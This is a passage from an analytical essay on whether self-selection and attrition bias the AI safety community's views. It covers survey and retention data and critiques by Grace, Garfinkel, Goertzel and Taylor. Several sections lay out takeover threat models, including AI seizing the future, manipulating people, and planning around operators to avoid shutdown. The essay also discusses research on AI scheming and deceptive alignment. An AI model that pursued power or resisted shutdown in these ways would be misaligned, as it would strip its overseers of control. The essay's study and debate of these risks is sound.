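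The two results are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey isn't obviously more representative. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analyzed came from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts. They also offered no payment, while AI Impacts paid respondents partly so that people with little interest in the topic would take part.

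### What insiders think of one another

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and other work on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median was 25 percent, and the lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. The questions differed somewhat, and AI had advanced in the meantime. But the organizers had invited people who work on existential risk, so nearly everyone there had already self-selected into the field.

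An older pair of surveys covers more junior people. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. AE Studio, a company that promotes neglected approaches to alignment, recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so people who no longer read those sites would not have seen the invitation.

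Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. About 55 percent called themselves politically progressive, and four people called themselves conservative. Only about 40 percent had been involved for two years or more. Either rapid growth or high turnover could explain this. The share would be the same in a field that grew 58 percent a year and lost nobody as in a field of constant size that lost and replaced 37 percent of its members each year. To tell which explanation was right, AE Studio would have needed to know how many people had left.

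The respondents also misjudged one another. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that the community as a whole did. They generally disagreed that making AI safer and making it more capable are incompatible aims, but predicted that their colleagues would agree. (They were much better at guessing which lines of research their colleagues favored.)

The effective altruists made a similar mistake, overestimating one another's support for work on AI. On average, they rated AI and other existential risks 3.84 out of 5 as causes to work on, but they expected an average of 4.43. About a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future and usually include reducing AI risk, but they had predicted that more than 40 percent would agree.

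This suggests another reason objections go unheard. A member who overestimates how convinced the others are may keep quiet about a doubt that many of them share. The group would then sound more unanimous than it is, even if nobody with doubts had left.

### Three estimates of how many people stay

The longest-running data on departures come from the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in effective altruism. Wildeford's *EA Survey 2018* estimates that about 16, 60 or 74 percent of members were still around after four or five years, depending on the method.

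The lowest figure comes from matching email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16 percent gave the same one in the 2017 survey and 15 percent did in the 2018 survey. (These gaps are two and three years, though Wildeford describes them as four to five in the conclusion.) Of those who gave an address in 2017, only 27 percent gave the same one a year later. Three quarters of a movement are unlikely to have quit in one year, so most of the missing people had probably changed their address, left it out or skipped a long questionnaire.

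The middle figure is based on the year people said they joined. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014. In 2018, 885 people said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which is 59 percent as many. This method doesn't need email addresses, but it assumes the survey reached the same share of members both times. Suppose effective altruism had 3,000 members in 2014, half of whom took the survey, and only a third of those still involved took it in 2018. The 885 would then represent 2,655 people, and 88 percent would have stayed.

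The highest retention figure comes from Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate 10 percent of their income. In 2014 it estimated that 5.8 percent of them stopped giving or stopped answering its messages each year. If that rate held for five years, 74 percent would remain. Wildeford thinks 74 percent is probably too high, because it extrapolates from a single year.

So each method defines staying differently, as answering from the same address, answering at all, or continuing to donate. People could do any of these after they stop worrying about AI risk. For example, a donor who decides that AI is harmless can donate to a malaria charity instead and still count as having stayed.

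### The most involved people

Departures are much rarer among people with jobs and friends in the movement. The attendance list for a weekend retreat that the Centre for Effective Altruism held in 2014 has 69 people on it. Six years later, about ten of them, or 14 percent, had dropped out of the movement, compared with one of the 24 speakers.

Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, put together several small samples of this kind. His rough estimates of how many people drop out or become much less involved over five years depend heavily on how involved they were at the start:

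| Group | Leave or step back within five years |
|---|---|
| The roughly 500 most engaged and socially integrated people | 10% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% |
| Keen followers with fewer social ties | 30% |
| People who have taken the donation pledge but do little else | 40% |

Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had left the community and stopped doing work that it considers valuable. Under that definition, an AI safety researcher who stops believing in the risk and moves to an animal welfare charity would not count as a dropout.

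Relying on records alone can overstate how many people leave, as a later check on attendees of the 2020 online conference EAGxVirtual shows. Of the attendees, 129 had said they worked for an effective altruist organization. A search of records from events, donations, surveys and the movement's forum, mostly by email address, found 70 percent of these people still active in 2021. Looking up each of the other 39 on LinkedIn and employers' websites showed that most had kept their job, found a similar one or stayed involved in some other way, and only six seemed to have left.

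That puts retention at about 95 percent a year, or 79 percent over five years if the rate stays constant, which is close to Todd's estimate for the 2,000 most engaged people. The check didn't record why the six leavers left, and even careful interviews with so few people would reveal little about why people leave in general.

### The reasons people give

*Retention in EA* (West, 2021) describes interviews with about 20 people who knew a lot about why members stay or leave, most of them local group organizers. Eleven said people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes, seven mentioned a major life event such as a move or a child, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. West later broke down the second category: five interviewees had mentioned culture, four conflict and only one disagreement about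 causes.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that lost conviction drives people out, because West interviewed organizers, not the people who left. Someone who has quietly stopped believing in a group's mission may well tell a friendly organizer that work has become busy. That excuse is often true, and people who lose interest in something tend to stop making time for it.

The 2019 EA Survey put a similar question to a larger group. It asked respondents to think of someone who had become less engaged and to choose reasons from a list. The answers of 421 people were spread fairly evenly:

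| Reason for disengaging | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Lack of interest in the movement's ideas, or of motivation | 31% |
| Bad experiences with other members | 30% |
| Lack of concrete ways to take part | 28% |
| Lack of friends interested in the movement | 25% |
| Changed life circumstances | 21% |

None of these options mentions AI. "Lack of interest" comes closest to lost belief, but it would also cover someone who still thinks AI is dangerous and finds the meetings dull. The survey also asked about people who might have been a good fit for the movement, and its analysts noted that this wording makes respondents less likely to mention people who left because they fundamentally disagreed with it.

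David Moss, who worked on the EA Survey, compared the two sources in a comment on West's post. He liked the interviews' open questions because a fixed list of answers pushes people toward the answers on it. The survey's sample, however, was much larger and probably more representative. He would have preferred a new survey with better options, perhaps based on West's categories. But those categories would still group disagreements about AI with personality clashes.

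In the 2019 survey, 18 percent of respondents said their own enthusiasm had fallen over the previous year. The most common explanation was being busy (18 percent), followed by a mismatch between their favored causes and the movement's (12 percent). Some were frustrated that one cause had come to dominate. These people still filled in the survey, so they had at most begun to leave.

Complaints about AI became more visible later. Longterm Wiki summarizes a survey from around the start of 2024, a little over a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. Thirty-nine percent of respondents had become less engaged over the past year. Their concerns about the movement included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk, poor leadership and a lack of diversity. Someone who complains about the emphasis on AI may think the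 danger is imaginary, may think it is real but that work on it already has enough money, or may care more about animals.

### Engagement and concern about AI

People who are more involved in effective altruism give AI a higher priority. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, 47 percent of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to a longtermist cause, compared with 26 percent of the less engaged. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of the 2024 survey, reports that engagement is by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities. Highly engaged respondents would give 39 percent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, and the less engaged would give 30 percent.

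This pattern would be expected if people who doubt the importance of AI become less involved or leave, but also if people come to care about AI by spending time with those who already do. If selection alone explained the 2022 figures and everyone had started out like the less engaged group, people with other priorities would have to be only 40 percent as likely as longtermists to become highly engaged and stay that way.

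There is good evidence for persuasion too. Rethink Priorities reports that 42 percent of respondents to the 2019 survey had changed their main cause since joining, and that 54 percent of those had moved toward the long-term future and existential risk. That is about 23 percent of all respondents, slightly more than the 21-point gap between the engaged and the less engaged in 2022. Some people moved the other way, so the net shift was smaller. The figures also leave out anyone who changed their mind about AI and then left the movement, so they probably overstate how one-sided the changes were.

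AI safety organizations publish much less about the people they lose. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published why students drop out of its courses. Some of the MATS alumni who don't work in the field may have decided that the risk is small, but others may be finishing a degree or failing to find a job. MATS's voluntary alumni survey can't show which reasons are most common, because it mostly reached successful alumni. Among roughly 650 current and former fellows of nine AI safety programs, including MATS, 11 percent took another fellowship afterward. Some of them may have believed in the risk but been unable to find a job in the field.

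### Do people who lose conviction leave?

Some evidence suggests that doubters often stay. When West asked why people remain involved, 12 of the 20 or so interviewees mentioned friends and community, seven career benefits, and six moral motivation or wanting to have an impact. Someone who stays for their friends and job still has a reason to be there after losing a belief, but they may be less inclined to argue with those friends.

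The 2019 survey also asked how excited people would be to introduce a suitable friend to the movement. Long-standing members were somewhat less excited than newcomers. If the unenthusiastic left first and nobody else changed, long-standing members should have been the most excited. Members may lose enthusiasm faster than the unenthusiastic leave. But the result at least counts against the idea, suggested by Yudkowsky's theory of evaporative cooling, that departures leave a movement made up of its most fervent members.

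Enthusiasm for effective altruism isn't the same as belief in AI risk, though, and the EA Survey could provide a more direct test. Respondents rate how much priority AI should get, and many give an email address. Rethink Priorities could use the addresses to check whether people who rate AI low one year are less likely to answer the next year's survey. Many people change addresses or skip a year, but this would matter little if it happened equally often among those who rate AI high and those who rate it low. If 27 percent of the high raters came back and only 22 percent of the low raters did, analysts would need about 1,150 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and they could reach that number by combining several years of surveys.

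Until someone does this, a high retention rate can't rule out that doubters leave at a much higher rate than believers. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, 100 have serious doubts about AI risk. If 4 percent of the believers and 14 percent of the doubters leave in the first year, the community keeps 95 percent of its members, the same rate as among the EAGxVirtual attendees. If these rates continue for five years and nobody joins or changes their mind, 734 believers and 47 doubters will remain, and the doubters' share will fall from 10 percent to 6 percent. If everyone had left at the same rate of 5 percent a year, almost the same number of people would remain, but the doubters' share would still be 10 percent.

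## What critics who stay in the community object to

Katja Grace, Ben Garfinkel and most other well-known critics who stayed in the AI safety community think its case for worry is weaker than many of their colleagues believe. They still think the danger deserves a good deal of work, and hardly any call it imaginary. The remaining critics would hold such views if people who reject the case leave, but they would hold much the same views if the case were roughly right and only the size of the danger and the details were open to dispute.

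### Katja Grace's list of gaps

Grace divides the case into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future. For each claim, she lists the gaps she sees and describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered.

Grace objects to the first claim because "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A perfect maximizer, which always does whatever best serves its goal, would try to take control of nearly everything. But no physical system can do the calculations this requires, and a system can be good at achieving something without searching for every possible way to do it. Grace imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes. It would not try to improve itself or invent strange new ways of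 tidying. Companies might prefer such machines, because a ruthless maximizer would cause its owner trouble in small ways too.

Grace answers the second claim by disputing Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile. He argued that leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. She replies that AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave the nose off a face, though a child drawing from memory might. A system that learns values from many examples might similarly get close enough. She makes an exception for systems that only pretend to share their trainers' values, since those could have almost any values.

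Grace's main objection to the third claim is that people owe their power more to society than to individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might spend all day getting a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. So an AI somewhat smarter than any person may still be far less capable than a civilization. Grace admits that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, which weakens this objection.

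She also points out that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things no individual can, yet people keep them more or less under control. If corporations are safer because they consist of people, the argument about AI should include that premise.

Grace objects mainly to steps two, three and four of the compressed version of Carlsmith's argument. Her objections concern the size of the risk. She concludes that the risk is "a reasonable concern" but can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

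The most thorough reply came from Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They call a system goal-directed if it reliably achieves some outcome, however it works inside. They argue that people will want AI to achieve harder and harder things, such as preventing all disease or winning an election against opponents who also use AI. A system that does something humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it, and many of these involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They add that even if slightly superhuman systems can't overpower society, companies will keep building more capable ones.

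They agree with Grace that small errors in an AI's values can be harmless. Suppose U(s) is how good an outcome s really is, U′(s) is how good the AI thinks it is, and the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses s′ and the best outcome is s\*, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε. But Jenner and Treutlein expect the errors to be small only in situations that people can easily judge. Outside those situations there may be no useful limit on ε.

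This is a good answer to the house-tidying machine, but it leaves open whether people would notice problems and fix them in time. Jenner and Treutlein think they probably wouldn't, and consider this a likely source of disagreement. One commenter replied that the ability an AI would need to take over would keep rising as people got better at controlling AI and used some systems to watch others. He noted that modern weapons have made each soldier far more powerful, but a soldier who wants to seize a country still has to persuade much of the army to join in.

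### Ben Garfinkel and the classic arguments

Garfinkel was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) argued for measured skepticism. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* very compelling.

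In that argument, engineers make AI steadily more capable while other people work out what goals to give it, and disaster follows if those people don't finish in time. Garfinkel thinks a system's goals and abilities usually develop together. Someone who trained a cleaning robot only to minimize dust would notice the mistake long before the robot could take over the world, and probably while its abilities were still basic. He also doubts that AI will go from unimpressive to overwhelming in one jump. If progress is smoother, people can learn from earlier, smaller failures. He mainly objects to steps two and four.

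In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 percent. He thought this was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected in that discussion that insiders had already noticed many of these flaws, and linked to four of his own posts and comments. He was pessimistic about AI, but mostly for reasons that the classic arguments left out. Garfinkel agreed that Grace and Robin Hanson had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. But he thought many insiders had become skeptical of the classic arguments only in the previous two or three years, partly because of a 2018 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano against a very sudden takeoff. Garfinkel saw no clear reason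 why someone couldn't have written that post in the mid-2000s.

Trammell's model would predict a delay of ten years or more in a community where few people look for flaws. But insiders did find these flaws, and many of their colleagues accepted them. Garfinkel also remembered a period when people inside the community seemed to think all existing criticisms were weak. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah's memories matched his, but another colleague's mostly didn't.

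Many insiders who gave up the classic arguments adopted newer ones. The best known of these is about mesa-optimization, in which a system trained for one goal ends up pursuing a different one. Garfinkel warned that people who took so long to see problems with the old arguments might also be misjudging the new ones. One reader replied that the old arguments were overextended rather than wrong, and that the new ones add evidence for the same basic ideas. A community that replaces its arguments and keeps its conclusion may be rationalizing, or it may be getting better at describing a real problem. Knowing whether the newer arguments persuade people who rejected the older ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

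### Dangers that nobody can analyze well

Garfinkel also suggested a reason for the community's concern that doesn't depend on anyone leaving. In a short post, he noted that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze.

Suppose ten possible catastrophes each seem 10 percent likely at first, and a clear analysis of any one has a 90 percent chance of making people less worried about it. If researchers manage to analyze five, they will on average become less worried about four or five of them. The other five stay at 10 percent because nobody can say much about them. Almost all the dangers that still look serious are then ones nobody understands, even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

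He thinks AI fits this description. Climate scientists have evidence from past temperature changes and models with some record of success. When he wrote, AI risk researchers had to rely on loose analogies, ambiguous concepts, present-day systems that might differ greatly from future ones, and a single precedent in human evolution. Even if the risk was small, it was hard to see how they could become confident of that.

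This objection is about size, and Garfinkel says it doesn't make the community irrational. Someone can expect clearer thinking to reduce their worry, yet be unable to rule out that it would greatly increase it. That person may reasonably work on AI first, even if the work later looks misguided.

Garfinkel adds that when evidence is weak, people's starting points matter a lot. Some insiders ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone, as if the probability began near 50 percent and needed evidence to bring it down. He starts with a low probability and wants arguments to raise it. An entry filter would tend to separate these two groups, because an inconclusive argument leaves only the first group worried.

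### Studies of scheming, and an old mistake about apes

In a 2025 paper, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, compared research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies. They work on many of the same questions as the AI safety community but write about it as outsiders.

The researchers quoted in Transformer fear that people worried about AI may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", as Herbert Terrace did with his chimpanzee, Nim. In the 1970s, Terrace was one of several scientists who believed they had taught apes to use language. He at first thought Nim was making sentences, but when he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made.

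Their criticism concerns the evidence for step three, that some deployed systems will seek power, and doesn't show that the step is false. If every study of scheming were worthless, the argument would lose its experimental support, but Carlsmith's reasons for expecting power-seeking would remain.

The paper also suggests that an entry filter can affect experiments as well as opinions. Someone who thinks scheming is far-fetched is unlikely to spend a year looking for it, so believers design most of the tests and decide what counts as a positive result. But outsiders can rerun an experiment even if they distrust the people who designed it, and they can't check a hunch that way. Believers can also change their minds when they look at the evidence, as Terrace did when he checked his tapes.

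### Objections to strategy

Some insider critics accept the whole case for AI risk but dispute what the community does about it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed its popularity to the views of leaders at the AI company Anthropic and of grantmakers connected to them. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers to the field kept reinventing existing methods. In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own interpretability work, so people inside the community could evidently entertain this objection.

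Garfinkel's more basic objection is to describing the danger as humanity "losing control of its future", as many people do. He doubts that humanity ever had such control. Nobody chose for farming to replace hunting and gathering, or for states, widespread slavery and epidemic disease to follow. Competition pushed societies in that direction. AI could have equally unwelcome results even if every system did what its user wanted. If he is right, people who focus on technical alignment may undervalue work on coordination between countries and companies. One reader answered that misaligned AI could destroy humanity's *potential* to control its future, which matters even if people have never used that potential.

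### Lower estimates, same priorities

Garfinkel now directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, *Ben Garfinkel*). In a 2023 interview (Hear This Idea, *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*), he doubted that anyone could have steered the long-run effects of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. He thought accidents with out-of-control AI were the clearest case where people today might make a lasting difference.

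Grace still makes the case for worry. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, wrote that she was "thrilled" with a podcast version of it, and in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) she called those two dangers basically one issue. An interviewer once asked for her probabilities, which appear in *AI Probability Trees*:

- a 50 percent chance that by 2040 AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff
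- a 70 percent chance that AI agents control most such tools
- a 90 percent chance that those agents achieve their goals
- a 50 percent chance that most of the resources they control go toward bad goals

Multiplying these gives about 16 percent. She also gave a 25 percent chance that policy would slow AI by ten years, which would reduce the harm by 30 percent. Including this lowers the result to about 15 percent. Bad goals don't necessarily lead to extinction, so her p(doom) could be lower.

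Other critics are also skeptical but still take AI risk seriously. One blogger reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to explain why he disagreed with their near certainty. He put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent, but still encouraged many of his readers to look for jobs in alignment. Sempere (2023) also kept AI on his list of important risks in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*.

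Critics who stay in the community mostly argue that a catastrophe is less likely than their colleagues think, but still agree that the risk deserves priority. This is partly because anyone who thought the work pointless would seldom stay to criticize it. A person can also think the risk a hundred times smaller than a colleague does and still want to work on it, since even a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Insiders' agreement that AI risk deserves priority is therefore weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

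Reviewers express more extreme doubts when asked for them. Twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report estimated the chance of doom by 2070, with answers from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The median was just under 3 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent, and Garfinkel's estimate was 0.4 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, mainly because he saw only a 0.1 percent chance that alignment would be as hard as the argument requires and a 0.5 percent chance that power-seeking would grow into permanent disempowerment. An anonymous reviewer's estimate was below 0.001 percent, though the reviewer may have misread a premise. These reviewers are not a random sample, but two of the twelve came close to rejecting the risk altogether, a larger share than the best-known internal critiques would suggest.

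### Objections that are common outside and rare inside

A reader's comment under Grace's list argues that software can't become greedy or hungry for power because it has no feelings, and that people would have to be stupid to put it in control of everything. Grace makes neither point herself. In Field's survey, academics and industry researchers were much more likely than safety researchers to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

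These objections may be rare inside the community because insiders have answered them. Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume that an AI has feelings, only that it has a goal that more resources would help it achieve. People already give AI agents control of software because it saves them work. A system that can plan around its operators has a reason to avoid being switched off. Some critics may find these replies inadequate, but the replies are short and easy to find, and a critic who knows them would probably raise a different objection first.

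If a good answer made an objection disappear, most people who know the answer should have dropped the objection. Field's finding about people who knew the term "scalable oversight" fits this, but people's opinions about AI may have affected whether they learned the term in the first place.

Other outside critics have heard the replies to their objections and still hold them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advanced AI will spread through the economy slowly, that progress has speed limits, and that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful or realistic concept. They have debated these points at length with the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and neither side has persuaded the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections could still be wrong, but ignorance of the replies doesn't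 explain them.

Insiders hold versions of some of these doubts. Garfinkel expects gradual progress, and Grace thinks people with good AI tools might keep up with independent AI systems. Doubt about superintelligence itself is harder to find among insiders. Grace's list begins by supposing that someone builds superhuman AI. Jenner and Treutlein spend little time on whether this is possible because Grace doesn't dispute it, but they note that many skeptics would. AI's rapid progress has made doubt about superintelligence harder to defend, but it does much less to settle how quickly institutions will adopt AI or whether ordinary safeguards will be enough.

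Some outsiders see no reason to argue. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a response to his 2018 talk, complained that "We have no good critics", meaning nobody both qualified and seriously committed to refuting the arguments. In its account, machine learning researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng found the arguments so obviously wrong that they thought it enough to say so. This is an insider's description of why some skeptics never become serious critics. It shows that LeCun and Ng had little reason to develop a good objection, but not that they already had one.

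### Paying for criticism

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy sought better objections by offering $225,000 for six winning essays. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), the deadline was May 31, and work published since September 23, 2022 could also compete. Each essay had to address either when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, and the judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs about one of these questions. The contest succeeded one run by the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of FTX, which closed when the exchange collapsed.

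*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) left strategy, which insiders already find easiest to criticize, out of its questions and asked for the kind of objection that self-selection into the field should make rare. But the contest's terms could do little about who entered. In the discussion of the announcement, a reader asked for outside judges because the funder's staff had strong and unusual views about AI. Jason Schukraft of Open Philanthropy shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as its staff, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges, but the panel consisted of its own employees.

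The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, names the six that won:

| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
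| Wheaton | $37,500 | AI systems have less than a 1 percent chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past cases can supply a starting estimate of the risk |
| Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| Bates | $25,000 | Forecasts should account for uncertainty about each step's probability |

All six critiques concern the size or timing of the risk, and none is an argument that the whole idea of such a risk is confused. At least two, Pope's and Wheaton's, also appeared on LessWrong, so they were already reaching insiders.

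The judges rejected the conclusions of some entries but liked how clearly those entries stated them, and Schukraft thought another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. When a commenter on the forum announcement asked about the judges' own views, Schukraft replied that the winning essays hadn't collectively moved them "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical than Open Philanthropy, since the contest was looking for the best challenges to its views.

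A modest change of mind could mean that the judges already knew the best objections and had answered them, or that they were hard to persuade, like the 11 skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate. A funder could find out which by giving the same essays to judges with no settled view and seeing how much their views change.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 forecasting tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI, although the project hadn't entered the contest. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament itself, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's research over the next three years. These decisions count against the idea that the field's main funder simply punishes doubt.

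The contest was still a small incentive to develop a new objection. The prizes averaged about $1,670 per entry across 135 entries, enough to pay for 33 hours of work at $50 an hour. The median skeptic in the institute's debate spent 80 hours on reading and argument alone. A contest like this mostly collects objections that people have already worked out, but the forecaster Sempere quoted was worried about objections that would take years to develop.

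## What former members and lapsed sympathizers say

Insiders already knew most of the technical objections raised by people who left the AI safety community or stopped believing in AI existential risk. Former members add more when they describe how the community recruits, how fear affects its members, and which of its values they reject. Several critics also expected AI to progress slowly, and those predictions have done badly.

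### Ben Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded a series of conferences on AGI, once had the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He ran OpenCog but none of the institute's other research. When the institute decided that the project no longer fit its focus, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. He doesn't say that he ever shared the institute's fears, so giving up the title doesn't show that he changed his mind about them.

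He explained his disagreement in October 2010, after people influenced by the institute filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One of them compared building AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel's essay, which also appeared on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, disputes what he calls the "Scary Idea". This is the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race. He complained that nobody had written out a clear argument for it, so he assembled one himself:

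1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself so quickly that nobody can stop it (a "hard takeoff").
4. A hard takeoff that starts from an AI without a provably safe design will very probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

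Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because human values have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had very obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress toward that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth claim was.

He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof about a physical machine relies on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He preferred to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and use what he learned from their behavior to decide what to do next.

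In LessWrong's discussion of the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, a commenter replied that Goertzel had misdescribed the second claim. The main worry, the commenter said, was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to give an AI roughly human values in the first place, and would settle for crude substitutes. This is a good reply, because values that are durable in humans may still be hard for engineers to copy into a machine.

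Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and another commenter couldn't see why he then didn't understand other people's alarm. Goertzel's position is consistent, because someone with no idea how likely a disaster is can still deny that anyone has shown it to be "highly likely". By that standard, Carlsmith doesn't accept the Scary Idea either, since his estimates were 5 percent and a little over 10 percent.

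Insiders had heard Goertzel's objections before. He noted that Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all knew the institute's views well and rejected the Scary Idea. But insiders took a long time to act on the objections. By Garfinkel's account, many came to doubt the classic arguments, including the one for a sudden takeoff, only in the late 2010s. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote out the kind of step-by-step argument Goertzel had asked for, and a year later came Grace's list of gaps, which also disputes the fragility of human values. So an objection can be public for a decade, and come from someone insiders know, without changing many minds.

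### Jessica Taylor on incentives

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in a 2019 post on LessWrong that the widespread expectation of AGI within a few years or decades was partly a scam. She compared it to Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme, which worked the same way no matter how conscious he was of deceiving people, and she didn't mean that everyone involved was lying. She said she would have written a very different post, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing.

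Part of Taylor's evidence was a survey in which, as one reader summarized it, 73 percent of technology executives expected the "singularity" within ten years. She also looked at how AI researchers had replied on Twitter to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. Some objected that everyone already knew about the weaknesses he described, such as poor reasoning. Taylor asked why anyone should then expect AGI soon, and suggested that the executives and rationalists who did expect it might have been misled.

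She was also suspicious of secrecy. Some insiders wouldn't publish their reasons for expecting AGI soon, because a good reason might show others how to build it. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, defended the secrecy with a hypothetical Alice who knows that biological weapons are easy to make. If someone publishes an essay arguing that they are hard to make, Alice can't refute it without giving instructions to terrorists, so she says nothing and the public hears only the reassuring side.

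Self-selection usually silences skeptics, but in this example the worried person keeps quiet. Outsiders can't tell whether Alice has a good secret reason or no reason at all. As a compromise, another commenter suggested that people publish their forecast and say what share of their reasoning they were keeping private.

One critic replied that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive post about incentives to say AGI is far away. Another listed well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had recently said AGI was far away. Many in the field remembered when earlier hype had collapsed and funding had dried up, so they had a reason to sound cautious. If incentives push in both directions, the question of when AGI will arrive has to be settled by technical evidence rather than by pointing out incentives.

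Insiders debated Taylor's post at length, but much of the argument was over whether "scam" was a fair word for honest but biased reasoning. Objecting to the word was reasonable, but it took up time they could have spent on Marcus's criticisms of deep learning.

### Three mistakes a mathematician noticed

A mathematician and computer scientist who once thought AI safety would be a good career wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about losing that belief. The writer blamed three faulty ways of thinking.

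The first was misleading language. The term "self-driving car" makes people imagine a careful chauffeur who will work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. The writer suggested "pre-driven" instead, because the car's makers decided in advance how it would behave, and it will fail clumsily in situations they didn't foresee. Similarly, a neural network said to "learn to recognize objects" is really a fitted model whose output closely matches labels that people supplied. The writer had found no argument for AI risk that stayed convincing when reworded in this way.

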